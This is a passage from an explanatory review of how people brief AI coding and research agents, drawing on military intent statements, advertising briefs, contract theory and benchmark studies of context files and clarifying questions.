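Here *p* is the desired chance of finding the problem, *r* is the share of examples to which the requirement applies, *v* is how often the result breaks it in those examples, and *n* is the chance that the person notices. If a requirement applies to 20% of examples, the result breaks it half the time and the person always notices, they must check 29 examples for a 95% chance of finding the problem. Suppose one supplier in 50 has an apostrophe in its name, as in O'Neill, and the form always fails for such names. The user would have to try 149 randomly chosen suppliers for the same chance of finding the fault, but most people try only one or two.

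The finding about model updates also applies to regular users. If an agent has always labelled the boxes on its forms, the user has no reason to ask for labels and may not check for them after an update. The exact percentages are less likely to apply today, because the main experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025. Among those models, o3-mini guessed unstated requirements about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3, so newer models may well do better.

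### What developers put in context files

Users can also put their standards in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 public code repositories. They labelled the contents of a random sample of 332 by hand, using 16 categories.

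| Subject | Files in the sample that covered it |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including coding style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Maintenance | 44.6% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface and user experience | 8.7% |

The security figure represents 49 files. With a sample of this size, the true share among all files could easily be four points higher or lower, but that hardly affects the gap between security and testing.

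Almost half of the files did cover maintenance, for example by telling the agent not to change how other programs call existing functions. Testing instructions can also improve reliability, although many only list the commands for running the tests. Most of the qualities that the files rarely mentioned were ones the agent may be able to finish its task without. An agent can write slow or insecure code and finish without any sign of trouble, whereas an agent that doesn't know how to run the tests gets stuck straight away, which gives the developer a reason to add the command.

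The way the files grow is consistent with this explanation. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the coding tool, had changed more than once. Of 100 later changes the researchers examined, 66 added instructions and 19 removed some. They think developers add rules as new needs come up during the work. If so, a standard that people notice only when it is broken would be added after the first failure they see, and might never be added if they don't see one. The study didn't trace what prompted each change, so this is a guess.

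### When it is reasonable to say nothing

Users have good reason to leave out a standard that the agent already meets. Yang and colleagues found that models usually met the requirements from published prompts without being told, and that long lists made them miss other requirements. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also warn against assuming that developers have neglected a standard because they didn't mention it. Developers may review the code themselves or run automatic security checks, so the context file doesn't have to cover everything.

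The low figure for security therefore reflects only what developers write in their context files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues warn that an agent without security instructions may write code that works but is open to attack, though they did not measure how often this happens.

Users need some way of knowing that a default is good before they can rely on it. They can check the format by glancing at the result. To check security, a user who can't read code may have to ask a colleague or run a scanner, and a default that was good last month may have changed. The less visible a failure is and the harder it is to undo, the more sense it makes to state the standard, even if the agent would probably have met it anyway. For the supplier form, it is therefore more important to say who may change a bank account than to describe the layout.

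Even a good default covers only general standards. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues recommend telling agents to use parameterized queries, which keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. That advice suits almost any project, so a capable agent could follow it without being told. But one of the context files they quote includes a security rule about which users of that system may see which services, and an agent could not know this from general training.

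Coding style also varies from one project to another. One team that used Claude Code had a rule of indenting by four spaces. Before the rule was in the context file, 61% of the relevant lines the agent added broke it, compared with 11% afterwards. In a project that used GitHub Copilot, the rate fell from 20% to 8%. Two projects are too few to prove that the written rule caused the change, but the agents' earlier indentation was wrong only because these teams wanted something else.

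The supplier form has local standards too. A good agent may build in a login and protect the account numbers without being told. But suppose the finance team always phones a supplier before accepting a new bank account. If that rule isn't in any file the agent can read, the form will save the new account immediately, and the next payment will go there without anyone having phoned the supplier.

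## How people brief a colleague and how they brief an AI

A new colleague in the finance team would probably hear in their first week that someone has to phone the supplier before accepting new bank details for it. Evidence from armies and advertising agencies shows what information gets lost when people brief one another.

### Orders that still work when the plan fails

A military order has to be useful even when its author is out of reach and the situation has changed. US Army orders therefore give each unit a task and also include a statement of the commander's intent. This states the purpose of the operation and the end state, meaning how things should stand when it is over. A subordinate whose task has become impossible or pointless can then look for another way to achieve the purpose. The supplier request could take the same form:

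- **Task:** Update the supplier list and send it to Maria.
- **Purpose:** On Friday she is paying everyone we owe.
- **End state:** By Thursday evening she has correct bank details for each of those suppliers.

Suppose the accounting database is down all week. An agent given only the task might send the old list or wait. If it is also given the purpose and end state, it can take the bank details from recent invoices, skip the forty dormant suppliers, and tell Maria which accounts it couldn't confirm.

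The US Army added commander's intent to its doctrine in 1982, modeled on *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, a nineteenth-century German practice. German commanders gave up some control so that officers on the spot could act on their own judgment. These commanders knew each subordinate well, and the subordinates trusted them to support a decision made in good faith. The American manual of 1993 defined what an intent statement should contain but didn't mention trust or personal knowledge. Similarly, an AI agent starting a new session may have a statement of intent but no shared history with the person who wrote it.

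The 1993 manual also called for a short statement, because a long description of how the commander pictures the battle tends to discourage initiative. Officers didn't always follow this advice. The researcher Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, ranging from 21 to 484 words. At one training exercise, a brigade commander wrote a long statement that mostly told each unit what to do, so a unit that couldn't carry out its part had no other way to meet his intent. He explained the purpose better when a battalion commander later asked about his own mission, replying that if the battalion commander got it wrong, another unit would not get through.

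Subordinates also need to know their limits and how their work fits with other people's. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave commanders a target, a route and 48 hours, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles. One brigade watched while two others fought for an objective, and Dayan later blamed the lack of strong control. Similarly, telling an agent that Maria is paying suppliers on Friday doesn't tell it whether it may write to the suppliers itself to ask for their bank details.

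### How often officers did what their commander wanted

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) discusses how well intent gets from one commander to the next. Shattuck, a US Army officer, had studied this in four active battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and had a week to write his own order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders under him then had a week to write their own orders and present them to him.

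Each company commander then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement had enough information to guide both decisions. He said what he expected each company commander to do, and later compared their decisions with his own.

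The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 decisions, or 53%, matched their intent. In three of these, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right decision by coincidence. In another three, the decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but he accepted it because the reasoning was broadly right. Excluding these six leaves 11 of the 32, or 34%.

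The lower figure reasonably measures how often the officers shared their commander's reasoning, but it may be too strict a standard for a task request. A user who gets an acceptable result by an unexpected route has no reason to complain. Counting the three different but acceptable decisions as matches brings the total to 14, or 44%.

The study had a small sample of sixteen officers. It tested only situations in which the original plan no longer applied, so these percentages don't show how often orders fail in general. It also had no comparison group working without intent statements, so it can't show how much the statements helped.

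The company commanders who matched their superior's intent had first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred to the intent statement. Those who didn't match his or her intent generally did not refer to the statement. Some of them stuck to their assigned mission after events elsewhere had put the larger aim at risk, while others would not act without more information. In some cases the company commander and the superior disagreed about what a military term meant, and a word like "delay" could lead to the wrong decision.

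Writing down the purpose therefore doesn't ensure that the reader will use it. The results also showed no link between matching decisions and how long the company commanders had served under their battalion commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, though a sample this small could easily miss one.

### What clients and agencies think of marketing briefs

A company that hires an advertising agency usually gives it a brief, a document describing what the advertising should achieve. Marketers and agencies have very different opinions of these briefs, according to *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted* (2021), an article from the IPA, the British advertising industry's professional body. The article draws on a BetterBriefs survey of 944 marketers and 786 agency staff, according to Campaign Canada.

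| Opinion of marketers' briefs | Marketers who agreed | Creative agencies that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketers write good briefs | 80% | 10% |
| The briefs give clear strategic direction | 78% | 5% |
| The language is clear and concise | 83% | 7% |

BetterBriefs sells training in writing briefs, according to Creativepool's *How much time are you wasting on bad briefs*, so it benefits if companies think their briefs are bad. McIntyre and Coyne's *The $200bn black hole* reports that the survey also found that half of Australian marketers had no training in writing them. That may be true, but it could also help BetterBriefs sell its training.

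The gap of about 70 points is between marketers' opinions of their own briefs and agency staff's opinions of the briefs clients send them, so it doesn't measure how often agencies misunderstand a brief. The two groups were probably not rating the same documents, and both had reason to be biased. Few people like to say that they write badly, and an agency can blame a poor brief when a campaign fails. The result fits the experiments on speakers' overconfidence in an earlier section, but it is much weaker evidence, because those experiments checked what listeners had understood.

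A later BetterBriefs study found almost the same split, 79% to 6%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *79% marketers feel good about writing briefs, only 6% of agencies agree* (2025). It shows that the opinions have lasted, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same company. The claim that bad briefs waste a third of marketing budgets is even weaker, because the figure is an average of respondents' guesses.

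According to BetterBriefs' *New global marketing study reveals creative industry's hidden challenges* (2025), only 15% of marketers and 23% of agencies said they always use the brief when they evaluate ideas. When clients judge an advertisement by something that isn't in the brief, a better-written brief would have helped only if they already had that requirement when they wrote it. They may instead have formed it on seeing the advertisement.

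### Two specifications of one project

An agency can phone its client, but a request to an agent is more like crowd work, in which someone posts a job online for strangers to do. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people delegate such work. Requesters often started with only a vague idea of what they needed, particularly for creative tasks, and improved their instructions after seeing workers get the job wrong. Workers had to guess when instructions had too little detail, and too much detail overwhelmed them.

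Petridis and colleagues then compared how the same person briefs a colleague and an AI. They recruited 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind. All had a lot of experience with AI, including research agents and coding assistants that work for long periods, and their jobs involved delegating work to people.

Each participant imagined being a manager with a new team member and chose a project that would take a few months, such as building a note-taking tool or planning a home renovation. They spent 20 minutes writing a specification (in effect, a long task request) for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. The researchers varied which came first so that practice or tiredness would not consistently favour either. They told participants that the AI was competent, used the latest models (then Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5),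 and could run code, search the internet and write documents, but gave no advice on how to write either specification. They then interviewed participants about the two versions.

The AI versions averaged 346 words and the human versions 175. Lengths varied widely, with standard deviations of 220 and 132 words. Both versions usually covered the same basic subjects, including why the project mattered, its goals, its milestones and when to check in. Participants mainly added three things for the AI:

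- **Prescribed outputs.** All 16 described in detail what the AI should produce. One researcher wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how novel his research was, with an explanation.
- **Named sources.** Eight said where the AI should look for information.
- **Check-ins.** Roughly half set conditions under which the AI had to stop or report. One engineer wanted an updated progress document every 24 hours, with findings, prototypes and screen recordings.

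Participants left more of the method to the colleague than to the AI. Eight suggested possible directions for research instead of assigning fixed tasks, and six emphasised the project's impact to make it attractive. Three asked questions, such as whether the colleague would be interested in trying something. Petridis and colleagues compare the briefs for a colleague to a compass and the briefs for an AI to railway tracks. The comparison is slightly too simple, because one participant who demanded daily reports also told the AI to explore as widely as it liked. None of the briefs for a colleague gave explicit permission to explore, apparently because participants assumed that a colleague would feel free to.

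### The beliefs behind the extra instructions

In the interviews, participants said that an AI follows instructions literally and misses their purpose. One engineer worried that if he told an AI to "use a database", it might choose a powerful system that would be very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to infer, without being told, that the project needed something simple and easy to maintain.

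Participants also expected an AI to carry on when it should stop. One designer said an AI would "just steamroll right ahead". Many participants wrote check-ins for this reason, and some also wanted them so that they could keep up with the AI's work. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested behaved somewhat as participants expected, since they rarely asked questions.

They also trusted a colleague's expertise more than an AI's, because the company had hired that person for it. They thought an AI knew a great deal but might apply it badly to their subject, so one researcher wanted to choose the background reading herself.

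The last belief was that an AI, unlike a colleague, could read everything. Participants kept the human versions short because they didn't want to take up too much of a colleague's attention and thought sending a pile of documents would be rude. One engineer imagined giving an AI every file he had ever written. Petridis and colleagues point out that these employees probably didn't see how much the computing cost. Longer lists of instructions have another drawback, since models in Yang and colleagues' experiments followed each requirement less reliably as the list grew.

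These interviews are good evidence of what the participants believed, but weaker evidence that the beliefs made the AI versions longer, because people explained their choices after making them. There is also a simpler contributing cause, since at least two of the published AI versions contain the entire human version plus some additions. The participants may have distrusted the AI, but they also had no social reason to cut anything.

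Nobody ran either version, so the study can't show whether the extra instructions would have produced better work. The models participants had in mind are also now more than a year old, and Petridis and colleagues expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as AI gets better at inferring intent.

### One researcher's pair

One participant wanted a review of research on how technology can harm disabled people. Both versions of her request open with the same background paragraph, which explains that researchers have no taxonomy (an organised list of types) of these harms. The versions differ greatly after that.

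| | For the colleague | For the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the work matters | Without a taxonomy, researchers may miss harms that mainly affect disabled people | The same paragraph |
| What to produce | A taxonomy, and a paper that sets a new standard for evaluating the risks | A paper with findings and discussion, an annotated bibliography and an appendix with all the data |
| How to do it | Begin with literature that connects disability studies and technology | Fifteen steps, marked "must follow strictly" |
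| When to talk | Regular meetings if the colleague wants them | Approval before the main search, several reviews of the method, and questions every five to ten articles |

The fifteen steps include several good precautions. For example, the AI has to classify a small sample of articles that the researcher also classifies by hand, and the two then compare results. This would reveal a disagreement about categories before the AI applied them to every article. A colleague might do the same without being told, but the brief for a colleague doesn't require it.

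The researcher said she first wrote a list of tasks for the AI, felt intimidated by how final it looked, and then added points at which the AI had to consult her. The check-ins were therefore partly a way to postpone decisions. She didn't have to know in advance which articles would be borderline, because the AI would show them to her. Such a check-in helps with undecided requirements much as a draft does.

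However, the taxonomy, the main thing the colleague has to build, doesn't appear in any of the fifteen steps. A capable AI might still work out that it should produce one, because the background paragraph mentions that none exists and the steps involve sorting articles into categories. But an AI that did exactly what the steps required could deliver a finished paper without a taxonomy. The longer version contains far more about the method and less about the end state, which was also the problem with the brigade commander's written statement.

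### Whether the AI was told the purpose

Petridis and colleagues show pairs of briefs from four participants, three of whom kept the purpose in the AI version. The disability researcher repeated her background paragraph. A designer exploring a new product gave the AI everything he had written for a person, including the aim of helping his team decide whether to invest, and added rules about reporting and tone.

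A designer who was planning to renovate his house in San Francisco also copied his whole brief for a colleague into his brief for the AI, including his goals of understanding the planning process and avoiding common mistakes. He then added a list of places to look, starting with the city's building and planning departments. He said he wouldn't need to tell this to a person he had hired, and a good research agent would probably find both departments too. But he also asked the AI for recent renovations in the Outer Richmond neighbourhood, a detail missing from the colleague's brief. If his house is there, the colleague would have had to ask which neighbourhood it was in.

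The exception was an engineer designing an assistant for scriptwriters. In the published AI version, he replaced the opening with a note that he had removed the motivation. The opening had explained that writers often begin with only a broad idea and need help developing it. The AI version still gives some of the purpose, since it describes an application that helps a writer develop an idea for a film. But it omits the human version's requirements that the user and the assistant talk aloud and that the assistant ask clarifying questions. An example conversation might have shown both, but the engineer had left it to be filled in later.

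Four pairs can't show how often people leave out the purpose. Petridis and colleagues published only examples without confidential information, and chose them to illustrate the three kinds of addition.

The interviews suggest one reason why users might leave the purpose out of a brief to an AI. Participants liked not having to motivate or persuade an AI, but in an ordinary brief the paragraph that motivates the reader often also explains the purpose. The product designer told his colleague that the team had to move fast to stay ahead, which might make a person more enthusiastic but gives an AI little to act on. He also wrote that the work should help the team make an investment decision, so any reader would know to spend more time on costs and benefits than on interesting technical details. Someone who deletes the whole paragraph because an AI doesn't need encouragement also deletes this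 information.

It is unclear how much this matters for a long project. Removing the motivation from feature requests had only a small average effect in Kim and colleagues' coding experiment, but those requests already described what to build. A project lasting months leaves more choices open, so the purpose could plausibly matter more.

### Why logged requests look so different

The people in this study wrote long instructions for an AI, while most logged requests to coding agents contain little more than the problem or the requested feature. These findings describe very different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Kim and colleagues also found that 87% of the logged requests used a casual tone.

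The AI specifications in the DeepMind study were long compared with the human versions but short for the size of the job. At about six characters per word, including spaces, 346 words come to roughly 2,100 characters, only about one and a half times the average of 1,427 for the logged requests. Those requests mostly concern a single bug or feature, while each participant in the DeepMind study had to describe several months of work.

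Experience with AI is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. The participants were experienced users, but the developers in the logs had also taken up new tools early. Several other differences between the two situations could matter more:

- **The size of the job.** A wrong fix may cost a developer a few minutes, while a wrong start on a three-month project could waste weeks.
- **The time set aside.** Participants had 20 minutes to write and nothing else to do. A developer in the middle of other work might spend 20 seconds.
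- **Whether an agent was running.** A developer can type one line, see what happens and correct it. Participants had no output to react to, so anything they wanted to say had to go into the document.
- **The comparison itself.** Asking someone to write for a colleague and then for an AI, or the other way round, invites them to make the two versions different. Some participants might have written less for the AI if they had written only that version.

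All four explanations are plausible but untested, because the study didn't vary any of these conditions. A fairer test would give different people the same project, ask some to brief a colleague and others an AI, and let half of each group see early work and reply to it.

The contrast may also be smaller than it looks because Kim and colleagues left out context files and the plans that coding agents had drafted. Some of those plans may contain step-by-step instructions like those the DeepMind participants wrote by hand.

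Petridis and colleagues suggest that users might move from detailed instructions to broad goals as they come to trust an AI, much as managers do with new employees. If so, some of the short requests in the logs may come from developers who already trust their agents with small repairs. The DeepMind study can't test this, because each person took part only once and the analysis didn't account for how well AI had worked for them before.

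## How much a request should say

Longer briefs, like those for an AI in the previous section, are not always worth the effort. Writing more takes the user's time, but so does correcting an agent's wrong guess. Economists and legal scholars have long studied a similar trade-off in contracts.

### Why contracts leave things out

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that sets out what the agent earns for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises decades of work on why people can hardly ever write one. The paper is about the reward that a designer gives an AI system in training, but many of the reasons also apply to task requests.

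One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably don't mean it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee every such case. Even when they foresee one, thinking it through and drafting a clause for it may cost more than the clause is worth. Some conditions are also too hard to describe without ambiguity.

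People may also leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then. A user does much the same by waiting for a draft before deciding about the forty dormant suppliers. Telling the agent to delete them before the user has seen who they are could be worse than giving no instruction.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase then appears in her way. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over.

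Today's language models have learned many such conventions from human writing, so users don't need to mention every vase. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, nobody may care about the vase. So a user who knows what is in the boxes should say so.

### A rule for a single detail

The following simplified rule illustrates the trade-off for one detail, with all losses measured in minutes of the user's time. Nobody has fitted the rule to data.

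- *w* is the cost of thinking of the detail and writing it down.
- *p* is the chance that the agent's default is wrong.
- *c* is the cost of the resulting error.
- *r* is the chance that the agent asks about the detail.
- *q* is the cost of answering.

Writing the detail pays when:

*w* < *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *c*

The right-hand side is the expected number of minutes lost by saying nothing. If the agent asks, the user spends *q* minutes answering. Otherwise, the agent uses its default, which has probability *p* of causing an error that wastes *c* minutes.

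Suppose the user is deciding whether to add Maria's surname, which takes one minute to check and write. Without it, the agent asks which Maria half the time, and answering takes two minutes. The other half of the time it guesses, and 20% of those guesses are wrong and take 30 minutes to sort out. Leaving out the surname therefore takes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 4 minutes on average, compared with one minute to include it, so the user should include it.

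Now suppose the detail is that the list should stay in its current language. The agent would get this wrong only 1% of the time and would never ask about it. With the other numbers unchanged, leaving it out wastes an average of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to write the instruction.

A rare error can still justify a sentence in the request if it is serious enough. If a payment to the wrong account would take 50 hours to recover, a 1% risk means an average loss of 30 minutes. Needless questions also take time. If the agent asked about the language in half of cases, leaving it unstated would take 1.15 minutes on average, slightly longer than writing the instruction would take.

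The rule assumes that the agent follows what the user writes and that one detail doesn't affect another. In practice, models follow each requirement less reliably as the list grows. The burden *w* is also hard to estimate for a requirement the user hasn't settled, because the user has to decide before writing it down and may decide wrongly.

### What longer instructions achieved

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the requests supply the full context. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also reports that performance fell in an experiment with less context. This supports giving an agent the background to a job, though it doesn't show which further details are worth adding.

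GDPval also tested giving GPT-5 a general instruction, usable with any task, to check its work rigorously, look at the layout as an image, and avoid unusual characters and excess text. With the instruction, experts preferred the model's work 5 percentage points more often. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Someone has to write such an instruction only once, so it adds almost no work per task. However, GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may make these checks without being told.

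A complete request didn't guarantee a good result. When experts preferred the human's work to that of Claude, Gemini or Grok, the most common reason was that the model hadn't followed the instructions.

Context files are another way to give an agent more information without retyping it in each request. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on the same tasks with and without a context file. Of these tasks, 300 came from well-known repositories and 138 from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had added context files. They also had the agents generate their own files.

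| Context file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | Well-known repositories | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by an agent | Less familiar repositories | −2% | +23% |
| Provided by the developers | Less familiar repositories | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The agents did follow the files. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost.

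Context files may still be useful despite these results. For the less familiar repositories, a language model had rewritten every task description to include the expected behaviour and a detailed specification, so the agents already had much of what a sparse request would omit. Agents were also scored on whether their code passed tests, which may not check whether it follows a team's conventions.

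*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models and again found no clear effect on correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53% of its attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while the rates for GPT-5.5 were 59% and 57%. With at most 17 tasks per model, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference, so it adds little to the earlier result. The evidence on efficiency is also mixed, since Khatri cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which context files reduced running time and output.

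Some developers go further and agree on a whole specification with the agent before it writes any code, a practice called spec-driven development. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports specification files in 73,030 public repositories, but its conclusions about how people use these files come from 266 active repositories, 21 interviews and 99 Reddit posts and comments.

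Developers mostly used specifications for large pieces of work. An estimated 82% of the specifications in the sample described new features, and developers commonly skipped specifications for small changes, bugs and one-off scripts. Specifying more makes sense for a large feature, which involves more defaults that could be wrong and takes longer to redo. Agents drafted most of the specifications, so users' main work was reading and correcting them. Some participants found that reading a draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided.

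Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that had used specifications for months reported, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The researchers recruited people who had used specifications, often from communities devoted to them, so the sample probably favours people who like them. The researchers also didn't compare the same tasks with and without a specification.

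### What answers restored

A user can also write less and rely on the agent to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 coding tasks. They had GPT-4o summarise each bug report or feature request with enough detail for an agent to understand the general problem but not enough to solve it. On average, the summaries contained about 18% of the words in the original.

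To test whether agents noticed missing details, the researchers gave them either the full description or the summary and said they could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six models at this, asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. When the prompt stressed that success depended on having every relevant detail, that fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for 3% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at coding, never asked questions under any version of the prompt.

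In a separate test, the agents had to ask questions, which a simulated user answered from the full issue description, the developers' discussion and a list of the files to change. The answers raised every model's success rate, but no model did as well as it did with full information. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61% of its full-information success rate, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%. The full-information runs also included the developers' discussion, which a user reporting a bug would not normally have at the start.

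These summaries left out far more than most users would. LHAW, introduced in the first section, removed only one or two details from each task. A language model picked out short details, such as a file name or a date range, and estimated how important each was and how easily an agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues then tested agents on 285 altered requests, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user.

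The table gives results for the strongest models in the study. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use many different software services, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Complete request | Details removed | Removed, but able to ask | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
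| MCP-Atlas: GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| TheAgentCompany: Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |

On MCP-Atlas, answers restored a little over half of the lost performance. The 100% scores there occur because the researchers kept only tasks that these models could solve. Recovery is harder to measure on the other two benchmarks because some original tasks had several altered versions and others had one. This is also why GPT-5.2 could appear to do better on SWE-Bench Pro after asking than with the complete request.

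Questions helped mainly when the agent could not have worked out the answer. On the 50 MCP-Atlas requests whose missing detail had caused consistent failure in the researchers' trials, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 14% to 76% when it could ask. On the 20 requests where agents had reliably inferred the detail, it fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks that may be due to chance.

A user can influence how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. With the waiting user, the agent asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 26 points. With the busy user, it asked 124 questions and the score rose by 17 points, which is roughly two thirds of the gain from under half as many questions.

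Both studies tested asking under favorable conditions, with simulated users who answered immediately and had the missing information. A real user may be in a meeting or may not know the answer. Smaller gaps, such as the missing scope that research agents rarely asked about, are also easier to miss than those in Ambig-SWE. Neither study tested any of the strongest models now available, so current agents may ask more often and make better use of the answers.

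### What to write first

LHAW provides some evidence about which details matter most. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the altered tasks when it could not ask questions, grouped by the kind of detail removed. In LHAW, "constraints" includes conditions such as thresholds and date ranges, as well as prohibitions.

| Detail removed | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
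| Goal: what to produce and when it is finished | 48% | 32% | 61% |
| Constraints: limits, filters, dates and methods | 33% | 47% | 66% |
| Inputs: files, data sources and systems | 35% | 32% | 78% |
| Context: special terms, business rules and background | 75% | not tested | 83% |

These comparisons are rough because the MCP-Atlas figure for context covers only 12 altered requests, and the researchers chose the requests to include a fixed mix of harmful and harmless omissions. The comparisons still support starting with the finished result, because leaving out part of the goal hurt performance on all three benchmarks. In a bug report, the finished result is what the program should do after the fix, which was also the most useful field in the RealSWE experiment.

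Users should next state any input or condition that the agent could plausibly get wrong. Naming the source matters more in an office with four versions of the supplier list than in a code repository, where the agent can search for the right file and test its guess. A condition such as "only suppliers we paid this year" may not appear anywhere in the files.

Limits on damaging or irreversible actions also belong near the top, because *c* in the cost rule is so large for them. The benchmarks can't measure how much stating these limits helps, because a failed test counts the same whether the agent made a typing error or emptied an account. For the supplier list, the limit might be "Don't send bank details outside the company."

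It also helps to include local facts that the agent would otherwise take a long time to learn. One of the context files that Khatri tested included a warning that running all the project's tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the whole set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, could be chance, and did not occur with GPT-5.5. If the effect is real, though, the one-sentence warning saves about ten minutes each time the agent works on that project.

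### Where more text stops helping

Information that the agent can easily find adds little. Many context files include an overview of the repository, but in experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, context files did not help agents reach the relevant code in meaningfully fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for and reread the context file, whose text was already in its instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the project's ordinary documentation lacks, such as unusual conventions and quality requirements.

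How much a request needs to say about file locations can change as models improve. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it asked the user where to make the change and 38% of the others. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47% and 44%. The newer model seems to have needed the locations less, although the models chose when to ask, so the two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty.

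A vague detail can be worse than no detail, though the evidence is mixed. Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it by a phrase such as "the file" or "a specific shade of blue". Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the tasks after a deletion and 19% after a vague replacement. They suggest that an agent may notice when a detail is missing but is more likely to guess confidently when given a vague phrase. In the AM-Bench experiments, however, agents did better with an unclear hint than with none. The difference may depend on whether the hint narrows the choice, as "one of the blues in our logo" does and "an appropriate colour" does not.

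Instructions about how to do the work can also go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78% of specifications contain implementation details, such as function names or library versions, although the makers of the two most popular tools advise against including them. Developers included them when they thought the agent lacked the knowledge or skill to choose well. But 82% of the specification files had only one recorded commit, meaning that nobody had changed them since adding them. Many of these files record finished changes and don't need updating, but an agent that later treats one as current may follow a design the team has abandoned.

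People also often don't read long documents in full. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read their specifications only in part or had another agent check them. An agent can save the user the effort of writing a long specification, but if it invents a requirement, the user may approve it without seeing it.

Adding text to a request helps least when the agent already has the information it needs but carries out the task badly. Khatri examined attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent built the full optimisation the task required but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed a login after a request had failed, although the task required renewing it beforehand. A clearer sentence about timing might have prevented the login error, but telling the agent not to introduce bugs would probably not have prevented the bug in the optimisation.

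## How far misinterpretation begins with the user

When an agent sends the supplier list to the wrong Maria, the easy explanation is that the misunderstanding began with the user, who could have typed a surname. That explanation depends on four premises:

1. The request left a gap that mattered.
2. The agent's action fitted the words of the request but not the user's intent.
3. A fuller request would have prevented the mistake.
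4. The user could have prevented it more cheaply than the agent.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the company employs Maria Costa and Maria Lind. The user writes to both every week and wants the list to go to Costa, but nothing in the files or e-mail shows which Maria the user means. The user would answer if the agent asked, but the question would interrupt a meeting. The agent doesn't ask and sends the list to Lind. All four premises hold, since the user could have typed "Costa" in a second. Each row of the table changes one fact in this story.

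| Changed fact | Premise that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's sent mail shows the list going to Costa every quarter | 1 | The agent could have found the answer, so the omission was recoverable |
| The agent sends the list to Mario Conti | 2 | "Maria" could mean either of two people, and he is neither |
| The address book has Lind's address under Costa's name | 3 | The list would have gone to Lind even with the surname |
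| The user has forgotten that Lind exists | 4 | The user would have to check the staff directory before every request, while the agent sees both names when it looks up the address |

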